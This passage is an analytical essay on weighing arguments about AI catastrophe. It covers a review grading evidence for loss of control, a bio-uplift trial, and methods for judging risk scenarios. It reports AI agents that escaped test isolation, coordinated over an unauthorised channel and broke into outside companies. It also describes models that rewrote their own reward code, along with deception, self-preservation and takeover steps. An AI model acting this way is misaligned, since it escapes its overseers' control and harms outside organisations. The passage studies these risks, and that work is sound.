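To test the theory fairly, the two sides would have to make conflicting predictions in advance about AI systems that fall short of catastrophe. The six cases in the book's supplement were collected afterwards, so they don't count as advance predictions.

Reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score well, fails the third. Researchers knew about the problem before MIRI existed, though some people credit Yudkowsky or MIRI with predicting it. A commenter on the forum copy pointed to a 1998 paper about a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. New examples of reward hacking therefore don't support the book's theory over an ordinary textbook account.

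A better test might use the disagreement about whether safety methods keep working as models become more capable. Developers could take the training that stopped one model from cheating on coding tasks, apply it unchanged to a much more capable model, and measure how often that model cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that the book's supporters give an 80% probability that the cheating returns, and its critics give 20%. A reader who started with 50% confidence in the supporters' theory would move to 80% if the cheating returned and 20% if it didn't. Neither side has agreed to such a test, and one result wouldn't settle whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

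People can also make their disagreement precise by betting. Two commenters on the forum copy tried to arrange a bet about catastrophe, but the more worried one pointed out that winning would be pointless, because by then everyone would be dead or money would no longer matter. They therefore discussed having the sceptic pay the worried commenter $1,000 immediately and get back $2,000, adjusted for stock market growth, at the end of 2034 if the world was still normal. The sceptic put the probability of human extinction this century far below 1%, but guessed that there was a 25% chance of not being repaid for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. The terms would therefore have depended more on trust between two strangers than on their views about extinction. The worried commenter liked the idea but postponed it, partly to work out what probabilities to use.

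### Grading the evidence for loss of control

Researchers can also assess the quality of the existing evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) does this for loss of control, which it defines as a situation where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. It grades eight properties that an AI system might need to escape control, rather than complete scenarios.

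Uuk and colleagues chose 19 studies from 2024 and 2025, partly for their influence and their relevance to the danger. Some covered several properties, which gave 25 assessments. Three members of the team judged whether each study actually measured the property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They marked each answer "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" and settled differences by majority vote.

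A study with any "insufficient" mark counted as speculative. Depending on its result, a study with mostly "caution" marks made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, and one with mostly "reasonable" marks made it highly plausible or highly implausible. The authors then combined the studies of each property and estimated what stricter and more generous judges would have concluded.

| Property | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Stricter judges | More generous judges |
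|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but not its purpose) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
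| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
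| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". They stress that this label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and isn't a probability. They don't multiply the eight verdicts together, because nobody knows how the properties combine.

The reward hacking studies show why a striking result can get a low grade. In one of them, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were easier and easier to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, though nobody had trained them to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate it. Developers wouldn't normally train a model on such a series, so it is unclear how often the behaviour would arise in ordinary training.

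None of the 25 assessments was rated "reasonable" on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues think researchers may never be able to achieve that rating responsibly for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape and survive would involve letting it try. The weak ratings may therefore reflect limits on what researchers can safely test, which supports part of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about testing.

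The verdicts depend heavily on the graders. All three are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, although they graded the evidence less generously than a biased grader could have. They counted *Looking inward: Language models can learn about themselves by introspection* as evidence against situational awareness because the ability it reported did not carry over reliably to other tasks. Other graders might have counted it as evidence for situational awareness. The comparison with stricter and more generous judges varies how demanding the graders are, but not how they combine the grades. The authors also acknowledge that choosing influential studies probably favoured dramatic findings over dull ones.

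The review covers some steps of the five-step example better than others. Deception and situational awareness both bear on step 2, in which the system recognises safety tests and behaves well in them, but they received opposite verdicts. Replication bears on step 4, and the two studies of it have conflicting results. Step 3, in which competition leads a company to hand over control, is missing because Uuk and colleagues excluded cases where people delegate decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure.

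The studies also cover models only up to mid-2025, more than a year before the review appeared.

### A summer in the laboratory

AI takeover is only one route to catastrophe. In another, a person with no scientific training uses an AI system to make a biological weapon. That route depends partly on AI enabling beginners to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Researchers can test this in a randomised trial, as they would a new drug.

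Hong and colleagues ran a trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI systems and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

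These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a considerable effect. The researchers would have needed more than 600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI help made success less likely, to 2.62.

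An author can write "the AI talks him through the laboratory work" in a few seconds. Testing roughly that claim took a summer in a laboratory with 153 volunteers. The trial found that the models of mid-2025 probably helped a little but may not have helped at all. Companies had released better models by the time the paper appeared. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026, and this trial doesn't show how AI help would affect a trained biologist's work.

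### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, some evidence came from an unplanned incident outside the laboratory. Over three days in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

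In another case, which Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

The incidents bear most directly on step 4 of the five-step example, in which the system copies itself onto computers that the company doesn't control. They refute any argument that AI agents couldn't get out of a company's test environment or wouldn't attack outsiders without permission. But breaking into a computer is only the first part of the step. The system would also have to move its own files there, find enough computing power to run them, and remain unnoticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days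 after it ended, and OpenAI took four more days to find that its own agents were probably responsible. Worried readers can point out that OpenAI didn't know what its systems were doing for a week, while sceptics can point out that Hugging Face discovered the attack almost at once.

The evidence on step 2 is more ambiguous. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Nobody had given them that aim, so believers in alien drives can point to a system that broke the law in pursuit of a goal its developers didn't intend. An essay that Barnett and colleagues wrote months earlier suggests a different reading. They named reward hacking as one of the most plausible risks because existing systems already do it, and trying to find out how an examiner gives marks is very human. Both sides can agree that no one has found a long-term plan behind the agents'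 behavior. Unlike the system in step 2, these agents misbehaved during a test.

The companies' reactions matter more for step 3 than the agents' behaviour. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and paused more after the September incident. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the five-step example, the company relaxes its checks because a competitor is close behind. OpenAI was under similar pressure and still stopped. But it had also resumed its largest training run in late August and begun releasing a powerful new model on 3 September, less than three weeks before the next incident, which someone could cite as evidence that competition will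 eventually outweigh caution.

These incidents don't test step 5. No agent built up an income, took over essential services or resisted being switched off for long, and OpenAI contained the agents once it had identified them. Barnett and colleagues would expect this kind of repair during the intermediate stage between weak and powerful systems, but so would Yudkowsky and Soares, because in their account every system before the dangerous one is weak enough to stop.

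The incidents had real victims, so they have the realism that Uuk and colleagues found missing from the laboratory studies, but they lack the controls of an experiment. The 700 agents were exchanging messages, which makes them closer to one case than to 700 independent ones. They were also taking part in hacking tests, so it is hard to say how similar systems would behave when doing someone's accounts. Neither side had published a probability for such a break-in, so readers can't tell which side it should have surprised more.

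## Is it cheaper still to dismiss a risk?

Dismissing a risk story takes even less effort than inventing one, because anyone can say "that's science fiction" in a second without reading the story, while its inventor at least has to think of a plot. The dismissal may be right, but it gives no reasons that the story's author could check. A proper reply to it has to explain what the danger is supposed to be, why anyone takes it seriously and what evidence there is. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a long introduction for laypeople, addresses the objection "Sounds a lot like science fiction" right after defining its subject.

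### One sentence against 45 projects

The psychologist Steven Pinker once wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, and he called the concept "barely coherent". Baum (2018), in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, responded by citing a survey that had found 45 such projects, including DeepMind, OpenAI and one at Harvard, Pinker's own university. Pinker made his claim in one 29-word sentence, while the survey required a worldwide search for AGI projects.

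People may also keep relying on misinformation after it has been corrected. In experiments that Baum describes, people heard a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals and then learned that there were no such chemicals. They accepted the correction when asked about it, but still named the chemicals as the cause when explaining the fire. Baum concludes that preventing misinformation is often better than correcting it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* lists ways to do this, such as teaching prominent people about the subject and harming the reputations of those who spread misinformation.

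The fire experiments had nothing to do with AI, and false alarms probably stay in people's minds just as false reassurance does. For example, a reader may remember the diamondoid bacteria but forget what titotal found out about them. Baum's proposal about reputations is risky because his definition of misinformation includes any claim that later turns out to be false. He asks for extra care with claims that experts still dispute, but they dispute most claims about AI takeover, and nobody yet knows whose reputation should suffer.

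Even a reassurance based on good evidence can fail. *Don't Worry*, a blog post about an old argument that nuclear chain reactions couldn't happen, points out that the argument relied on how materials behave in nature. Engineers then changed the conditions with moderators, which slow neutrons down, and with plutonium. According to the post, the argument that AI systems make too many mistakes to be dangerous has the same weakness. Today's mistakes are reassuring only if engineers can't fix them, or if a system that makes them couldn't do serious harm anyway.

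### Three popular arguments

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observed that academics had published long analyses of how AI might destroy humanity, while critics mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Hardly any scholarly work set out the critics' position carefully, so the paper reconstructs three of their most popular arguments with explicit premises and conclusions. One of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't a neutral source.

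The *Distraction Argument* holds that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as biased systems, by attracting investment to AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates and drawing lawmakers' attention to the future. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, which they think ChatGPT explains better. Lawmakers did not ignore present harms either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. Other researchers have since tested the claim in an experiment. Even if the argument were sound, it would not be evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

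The *Argument from Human Frailty* holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious. We already have good reasons to guard against those failings, the argument goes, so we have little need to study takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues agree that guarding against human failings would reduce many risks, but we may have to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. The argument also becomes empty if its defenders count every possible cause of disaster as a human failing, because "prevent human failings" then means only "prevent disasters".

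The third argument, *Checkpoints for Intervention*, is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker put it most briefly: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. Others have argued that an AI would need people to supply its chips and electricity until the whole economy was automated.

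Swoboda and colleagues think any checkpoint after a superintelligence arrives would come too late, because the AI could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and keep copies of itself in many places. They find the earlier checkpoint more promising. To use it, though, developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before building it and then agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

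Their answer about the later checkpoints also takes fairly little effort to give. They define a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion, and infer that it would get past any obstacle. A security engineer would want to know how, as with the copying in the five-step example. The answer also doesn't cover systems that are only somewhat more capable than people, which an off switch might well stop. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can stop some of its work on its own, at least for a few weeks.

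The paper concludes that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to pay less attention to existential risk. It covers these three because they are popular, so stronger arguments may exist.

### The concreteness dilemma

A proponent who describes a catastrophe in detail gives critics details to attack, but one who leaves the details out sounds vague. When Yudkowsky wrote about diamondoid bacteria, critics attacked the chemistry. His defenders fell back on the claim that a superintelligence would find some method or other, which gave critics nothing to examine.

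It can be fair to object that a detail is wrong or that a claim is too vague to test easily. But a critic who uses both objections can reject any answer with little work. To avoid this, the critic could say in advance what would be enough. They might ask for one route described well enough for an engineer to assess, and accept that an error in it would count mainly against that route. In return, the proponent would have to accept that the error weakens their case.

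Optimists have the same problem, because "engineers will fix it" is vague, and anyone who describes the fix can expect critics to list ways around it.

### Losing to a stronger chess player

People who expect a catastrophe often respond to the criticism that they are vague with an analogy from chess. A beginner playing the world champion can be confident of losing without being able to predict the champion's moves. In the same way, they say, we can expect to lose to a superintelligence even if we don't know how it would win.

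The prediction works in chess because players have ratings based on earlier games. In the Elo system, a player who is rated D points higher than the opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 800 points, the stronger player should score 0.99 per game on average. Nobody needs to know a single move to calculate this, but somebody does need to have recorded the games behind the ratings.

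AI systems and humanity have no such record. In chess, both players also start with the same pieces, and a champion who gave up the queen and both rooks could easily lose to an ordinary club player. Humanity would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies. Defenders of the analogy can reply that a superintelligence might find moves that we don't know are possible. That may be true, but chess ratings predict results only under fixed rules, so the analogy would no longer support a reliable prediction.

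The analogy also assumes that the opponent wants to beat us, the shared premise that sceptics dispute. It does show that not knowing the moves is a poor reason to rule out defeat. Proponents have to argue separately that there will be a contest and that the gap in ability will outweigh humanity's head start.

### Who has the burden of proof?

In an unsettled debate, each side wants the other to have the *burden of proof*, the duty to supply reasons. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the writer Richard Hanania puts it on whoever tells the elaborate story. He says we don't accept most science fiction as a forecast, even though we can't say exactly where each book goes wrong.

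Hanania adds that sceptics need only one of their arguments to be right. If there are ten independent arguments against catastrophe, each with a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. He then lists eight arguments with probabilities that he says he made up, such as 35% for AI research stagnating indefinitely and 10% for AI turning out benevolent. Together they give an 88% chance that the pessimists are wrong. He multiplies the remaining 12% by a 60% chance that a solution exists and a 60% chance that politics will allow it, which leaves about a 4% chance that AI is an existential risk we can do something about.

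A commenter reversed the calculation by pointing out that one could just as well list many ways for AI to kill us, each of which would be enough. Both versions treat overlapping possibilities as independent, and Hanania admits that some of his arguments overlap. His rule about elaborate stories makes sense for a particular scenario, where every added detail lowers the probability. It has less force against the general claim, which doesn't specify a sequence of events. Hanania thinks a 4% chance is high enough for some people to work on the problem, but he objects to people who treat catastrophe as more likely than not.

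A reader who finds the arguments for AI takeover weak should lower their probability of it if a convincing case would be easier to make were the danger real. Suppose they start at 10% and think a good book on the subject would have a 60% chance of being convincing if the danger were real, but only a 20% chance if it weren't. If the book fails to convince them, their probability should fall to about 5%. Some proponents answer that a lack of proof is not evidence against a claim, so the reader should keep their original probability. That is correct only if a convincing case would be equally hard to make whether or not the danger was real.

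In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticizes another shortcut, the *safe uncertainty fallacy* of arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of it. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like every other future. Cowen also thought that the case for destruction is much easier to put into words than an account of how everything holds together, which is close to the asymmetry between telling and refuting a risk story.

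Alexander tried three interpretations of Cowen's argument on an imaginary alien starship, a hundred miles long, that is approaching Earth.

- *Disasters that kill everyone are rare, so this one is unlikely.* Nobody knows which past events to compare the starship with. For AI, one person can point to a hundred major inventions that humanity survived. Another can point to earlier human species, which more intelligent successors replaced.
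- *Extinction is only one of many possibilities, so it must be improbable.* Then we could make the starship safer by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit.
- *Without proof, the probability is zero.* Alexander compares this to early assurances that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had studied whether it did.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make us safe. But he also says a completely uncertain statement should have a probability of 50%, and this rule has the same fault as the second interpretation. Suppose we know nothing about whether AI will destroy us, enrich us or change very little. Only one of these can happen, so they can't all have a probability of 50%. Alexander's own estimate of the risk was 33%, which he reached by thinking about the arguments.

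Cowen's argument would be more defensible if it were about whether to build advanced AI. If nobody can predict the effects of building it, nobody can be sure that refusing to build it would be safer.

### The precautionary principle

According to the *precautionary principle*, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protecting ourselves against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a well-known version for environmental damage. Stronger versions require anyone who proposes a risky activity to show first that it is safe.

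The milder version of the precautionary principle only removes an excuse for doing nothing. It sets no standard for how likely the harm has to be or how much we should give up to avoid it. The main objection to the stronger version is that precautions also have risks, so the principle can forbid the precaution as well as the activity. Hanania worries that frightened politicians will delay an enormous benefit, as he thinks happened with nuclear power, and that without advanced AI, humanity might die in a pandemic or a nuclear war.

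Suppose a ban on advanced AI would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 4% to 2%, but raise the chance of a deadly pandemic that AI could have prevented from 1% to 4%. The ban would do more harm than good. If it raised the pandemic risk only to 2%, it would be worth having, other things being equal. We need estimates of both risks to choose, but we were supposed to use the principle when we don't have them. A *mere possibility argument*, which calls for action only because nobody can exclude a catastrophe, fails because nobody can exclude a catastrophe if we do act, either.

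### Safety cases

Developers could have a narrower duty to supply reasons. A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators already require safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. In step 3 of the five-step example, the company would have to produce one before letting the system run its data centres. The company might argue that the system can't copy itself, or that monitoring would catch it in time, and would have to supply test results for each claim. Outside experts would then look for flaws in the argument.

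There are good reasons to give developers this job even if the risk is small. They have access to the system, they profit from it, and they propose to expose other people to it. The alternative is to let them release what they like and pay for any damage. That may work for ordinary accidents, but it is little use if a catastrophe leaves no one alive to bring a claim.

A safety case is feasible because it covers one system in one setting, up to a stated level of risk. It would be impossible to write if it had to show that no AI system will ever cause a catastrophe. Someone still has to decide what the level of risk should be. A safety case can also contain mistakes, as the collider reports did, and a company that wants to sell its system may not look hard for them.

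### AI survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put the burden of proof on optimists, asking them to explain how humanity will survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two main ways.

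In a *technical plateau*, researchers never find a way to build such powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues object that AI has improved quickly and attracts a lot of money and talent. They add that AI may not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since millions of systems with roughly human ability could be a threat if they controlled much of the economy and weaponry.

In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Governments would have to agree that the danger is real, stop racing one another, and keep the ban in place for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident might bring governments together, but car accidents kill over a million people a year and have not led to a ban on cars.

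*Alignment* means that powerful AI systems exist but don't aim to destroy us. This includes systems that are indifferent to us, but even those might compete with people for energy and materials, or resist being controlled. And if some systems flew off into space, companies would build more useful ones.

In the last story, *oversight*, some systems want to destroy us, but we detect them and switch them off every time. Detection depends on fallible people and tools, and small risks add up over thousands of years, as they did in the safety plan with 100 ways to fail.

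Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of this by multiplying the four stories' chances of failing, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. They do this for several imaginary people.

| Person | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
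|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident and that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75% to put the risk below 5%.

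The method requires optimists to explain their confidence instead of just saying "it'll be fine." But it barely limits the answer, since the chances of destruction in the table range from one in ten thousand to two in three. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly describes this as the ratio of their chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and differ by a factor of about three. The estimates also cover a long period, so someone could accept a 5% risk over several thousand years and still expect very little danger this century.

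Hanania used the same arithmetic, multiplying the chances that eight reasons for optimism would fail, and got 12%, about twice the moderate optimist's figure. He presented this as an 88% chance that the pessimists are wrong, while Cappelen and colleagues call 5% a significant chance of destruction. They disagree much less about the numbers than about which side should have to justify its position.

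### Demands for evidence

A critic can ask for more evidence in one sentence, but producing it may take months of laboratory work. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noticed a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based" policy during the debate over SB 1047, the California catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed. Many of the people making them doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic.

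Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that such demands for evidence have often been a way to delay regulation. They quote three statements that the evidence is too weak to justify action and ask readers to guess the sources, which is hard to do without the answers. The statements come from a doctor's testimony about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about the California bill.

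They also argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. A good safety record is also weak evidence about a disaster that hasn't happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

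Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning certain uses. *Process* rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large systems, assess risks and report incidents. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to introduce process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures.

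The comparison with tobacco has a weakness. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, so asking for more was a way of ignoring it. The evidence for loss of control over AI is much weaker, and Uuk and colleagues called it only "weakly plausible" in their 2026 review. The danger also turned out to be real in all of the paper's historical examples. People must have used the same words about false alarms, when they were right to wait, so similar wording can't show whether someone is stalling.

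Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Readers should have known about these conflicts of interest, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

Process rules have drawbacks as well. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* reports the critics' view that precautionary measures are often premature and may block the benefits of AI. Casper and colleagues answer that documentation is a light burden compared with a ban, and that the biggest developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding work. They accept that the information collected might lead to stricter rules later, but say this would happen only if policymakers found it persuasive.

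The seventeen authors asked for less than the phrase "evidence-based" might suggest. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, but they also supported a registry and incident reporting, without saying what part regulators should play. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, so the main question left between the two papers is whether governments should make the reporting compulsory now.

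## How can a scenario be judged without rebutting every line?

Someone who has to judge a scenario today can't wait for better evidence, and few people have months to check every step. Philosophers faced the same problem in debates about nanotechnology and climate change, and they developed methods that take less work and don't require probabilities. Most of these methods examine what the author concludes from the plot rather than the plot itself.

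### Is the opposite just as possible?

In the early 2000s, people argued about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, much as they argue about AI now. Critics feared tiny machines that would copy themselves and replace humanity, while enthusiasts expected cheap solar energy and an end to major diseases. Nobody knew whether anyone could build the devices. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson observed that each side noticed the uncertainty in the other's predictions and played down the uncertainty in its own. He thought risk analysis had little to offer here because its tools estimate the probabilities of well-defined events, so he proposed examining the structure of the arguments instead.

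Many of them were mere possibility arguments. In the usual form, A can lead to B, B would be bad, and so we shouldn't do A. Enthusiasts use the same form, except that B would be good and so we should do A. Hansson doesn't reject all such arguments. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it could be loaded" is a good reason to stop him, even if nothing suggests that it is. But people can make a mere possibility argument against almost any action, since almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war.

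Hansson therefore proposed two tests for the claim that A might cause B. In the *test of alternative effects*, the reader asks whether A might also have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible as B and at least as important to bring about as B is to avoid. In the *test of alternative causes*, the reader asks whether B, or something equally bad, is just as plausible without A. For example, some people opposed nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between those who have access to it and those who don't. Hansson answered that any useful new technology could do the same, including the ones that would get the funding instead.

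To apply the tests to the five-step example, a reader first reduces it to a mere possibility argument: letting an AI system run a company's data centres can lead to copies that no government can switch off, so the company shouldn't do it.

A critic applying the test of alternative effects might suggest that the system could prevent a takeover by catching a hostile AI from elsewhere as it breaks in. If that is no less plausible than the scenario, the argument against handing over the data centres fails. The scenario's author can reply that a system could watch for break-ins without running the data centres, so the company can get this benefit and still keep control. This reply applies the test of alternative causes to the critic's own argument.

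Testing for alternative causes can also show that the original argument fails. If the competitor is about to hand over its own data centres, a takeover may be just as plausible whatever the first company does. The argument then gives the first company no reason to hold back, though it may still support a rule that binds both companies.

One person can carry out both tests at a desk, and they expose arguments that would work equally well against anything. The difficulty is that Hansson counts a possibility as "no less plausible" than another when we can't tell which is more plausible. So the less a critic knows, the easier it is to cancel an argument by inventing an opposite effect. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls such symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary" because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete.

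Hansson called the tests "a first beginning". He illustrated them with examples but didn't measure whether people who use them judge better. He also mentioned signs that a possibility deserves closer attention, including novelty and harm without limits in space or time. An AI takeover would have both, so it is harder to set aside than the remote chance that an ordinary decision will lead to war.

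### Which possibilities has anyone shown?

When an author says that something could happen, experts may have checked that it fits what we know, or the author may simply have thought of it. Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argued in *What's the worst case?* (2010) that scientists must distinguish several types of possibility, including these two, to properly convey uncertain knowledge about the future, especially about climate change.

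In Betz's terms, scientists *verify* a possibility when they show that it is consistent with current knowledge, which doesn't mean that it will happen. They *falsify* it when they show that it is inconsistent with that knowledge. Many stated possibilities have been neither verified nor falsified. A reader can split a scenario into separate claims and sort them into these three groups.

| Claim | Class | Reason |
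|---|---|---|
| AI agents leave a test environment and break into another company's computers | Shown to be possible | It happened in July 2026 |
| A system sends out a terabyte of its files in one minute over a one-gigabit connection | Shown to be impossible | The transfer would take more than two hours |
| Copies run unnoticed on outside computers for months | Merely stated | Nobody has shown that enough computing power is available without anyone noticing, or that it isn't |
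| The copies become impossible to switch off | Merely stated | It depends on systems and defences that don't exist yet |

The steps also have to be possible together. An AI system that can do the work of the best researchers may need thousands of specialised chips, while a small one may be able to run unnoticed on other people's computers. Both claims can be true even if no single system can both do that research and run unnoticed.

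The classification helps readers avoid mistakes that Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, found in climate and energy policy. One is to treat a merely stated possibility as impossible. In 2001 the United Nations' climate panel based its range for future sea levels entirely on model simulations that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, so the range understated the uncertainty.

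Another mistake is to conclude that an outcome is impossible because critics have refuted every known way of reaching it. Betz finds this mistake in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, though he thinks the collider is presumably safe.

A computer model's output shows that an outcome is possible only if the model's assumptions are consistent with what we know. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* can give 2027 as the arrival date of a superhuman coder, but that alone doesn't show that one is possible by then.

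The sorting takes expert help, though checking whether a claim contradicts what we know is usually easier than estimating how likely it is. Sorting can rule out claims that conflict with established knowledge, but most of the five-step example would remain merely stated, and the classes don't determine how to respond to such claims. According to the philosopher Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that only realistic possibilities justify precautions. Deciding which of the merely stated possibilities are realistic takes further judgement.

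*Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* argues that the usual arguments for working with possibilities instead of probabilities justify, at most, weighing the advantages and disadvantages of both approaches case by case. Betz's examples are good evidence that experts make these mistakes, but they don't show whether knowing the classification keeps experts from making them.

### How an "if" becomes a fact

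Authors sometimes turn a supposition into a fact without saying so. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thought this was common in the ethics of nanotechnology. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes sentences that begin with a technology that might exist one day and end with a consequence that needs attention now. By the second half of the sentence, the merely possible technology seems inevitable.

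One of his examples is ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who questions the research is complicit in murder, which leaves out whether the research can succeed.

A trend line can hide the same jump. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer by concentrating, and about four years later they could send 40. According to the minutes of a workshop, such communication might be as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that controlling a device by concentrating isn't an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so continued progress at the first wouldn't lead to the second.

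A reader can check a risk story by restoring the conditions it leaves out. Suppose an author writes, "If AI systems acquire hidden goals, their copies will take over essential services, so we must decide now how people will live under them." The takeover also depends on a company handing over its data centres and on the copies escaping and surviving. With those conditions restored, the sentence gives us a reason to find out which goals training produces today and how companies behave when a competitor is close, but it no longer supports planning for life under AI rule. Nordmann praised the debate about global warming because people first asked whether the trend was real and then how to slow it, without calling for an ethics of life under water.

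This method requires only careful reading. It rules out the jump from "could" to "will" but is not evidence against the possibility itself. It also applies to optimistic arguments, such as the claim that AI will cure cancer and that every month of delay therefore kills people.

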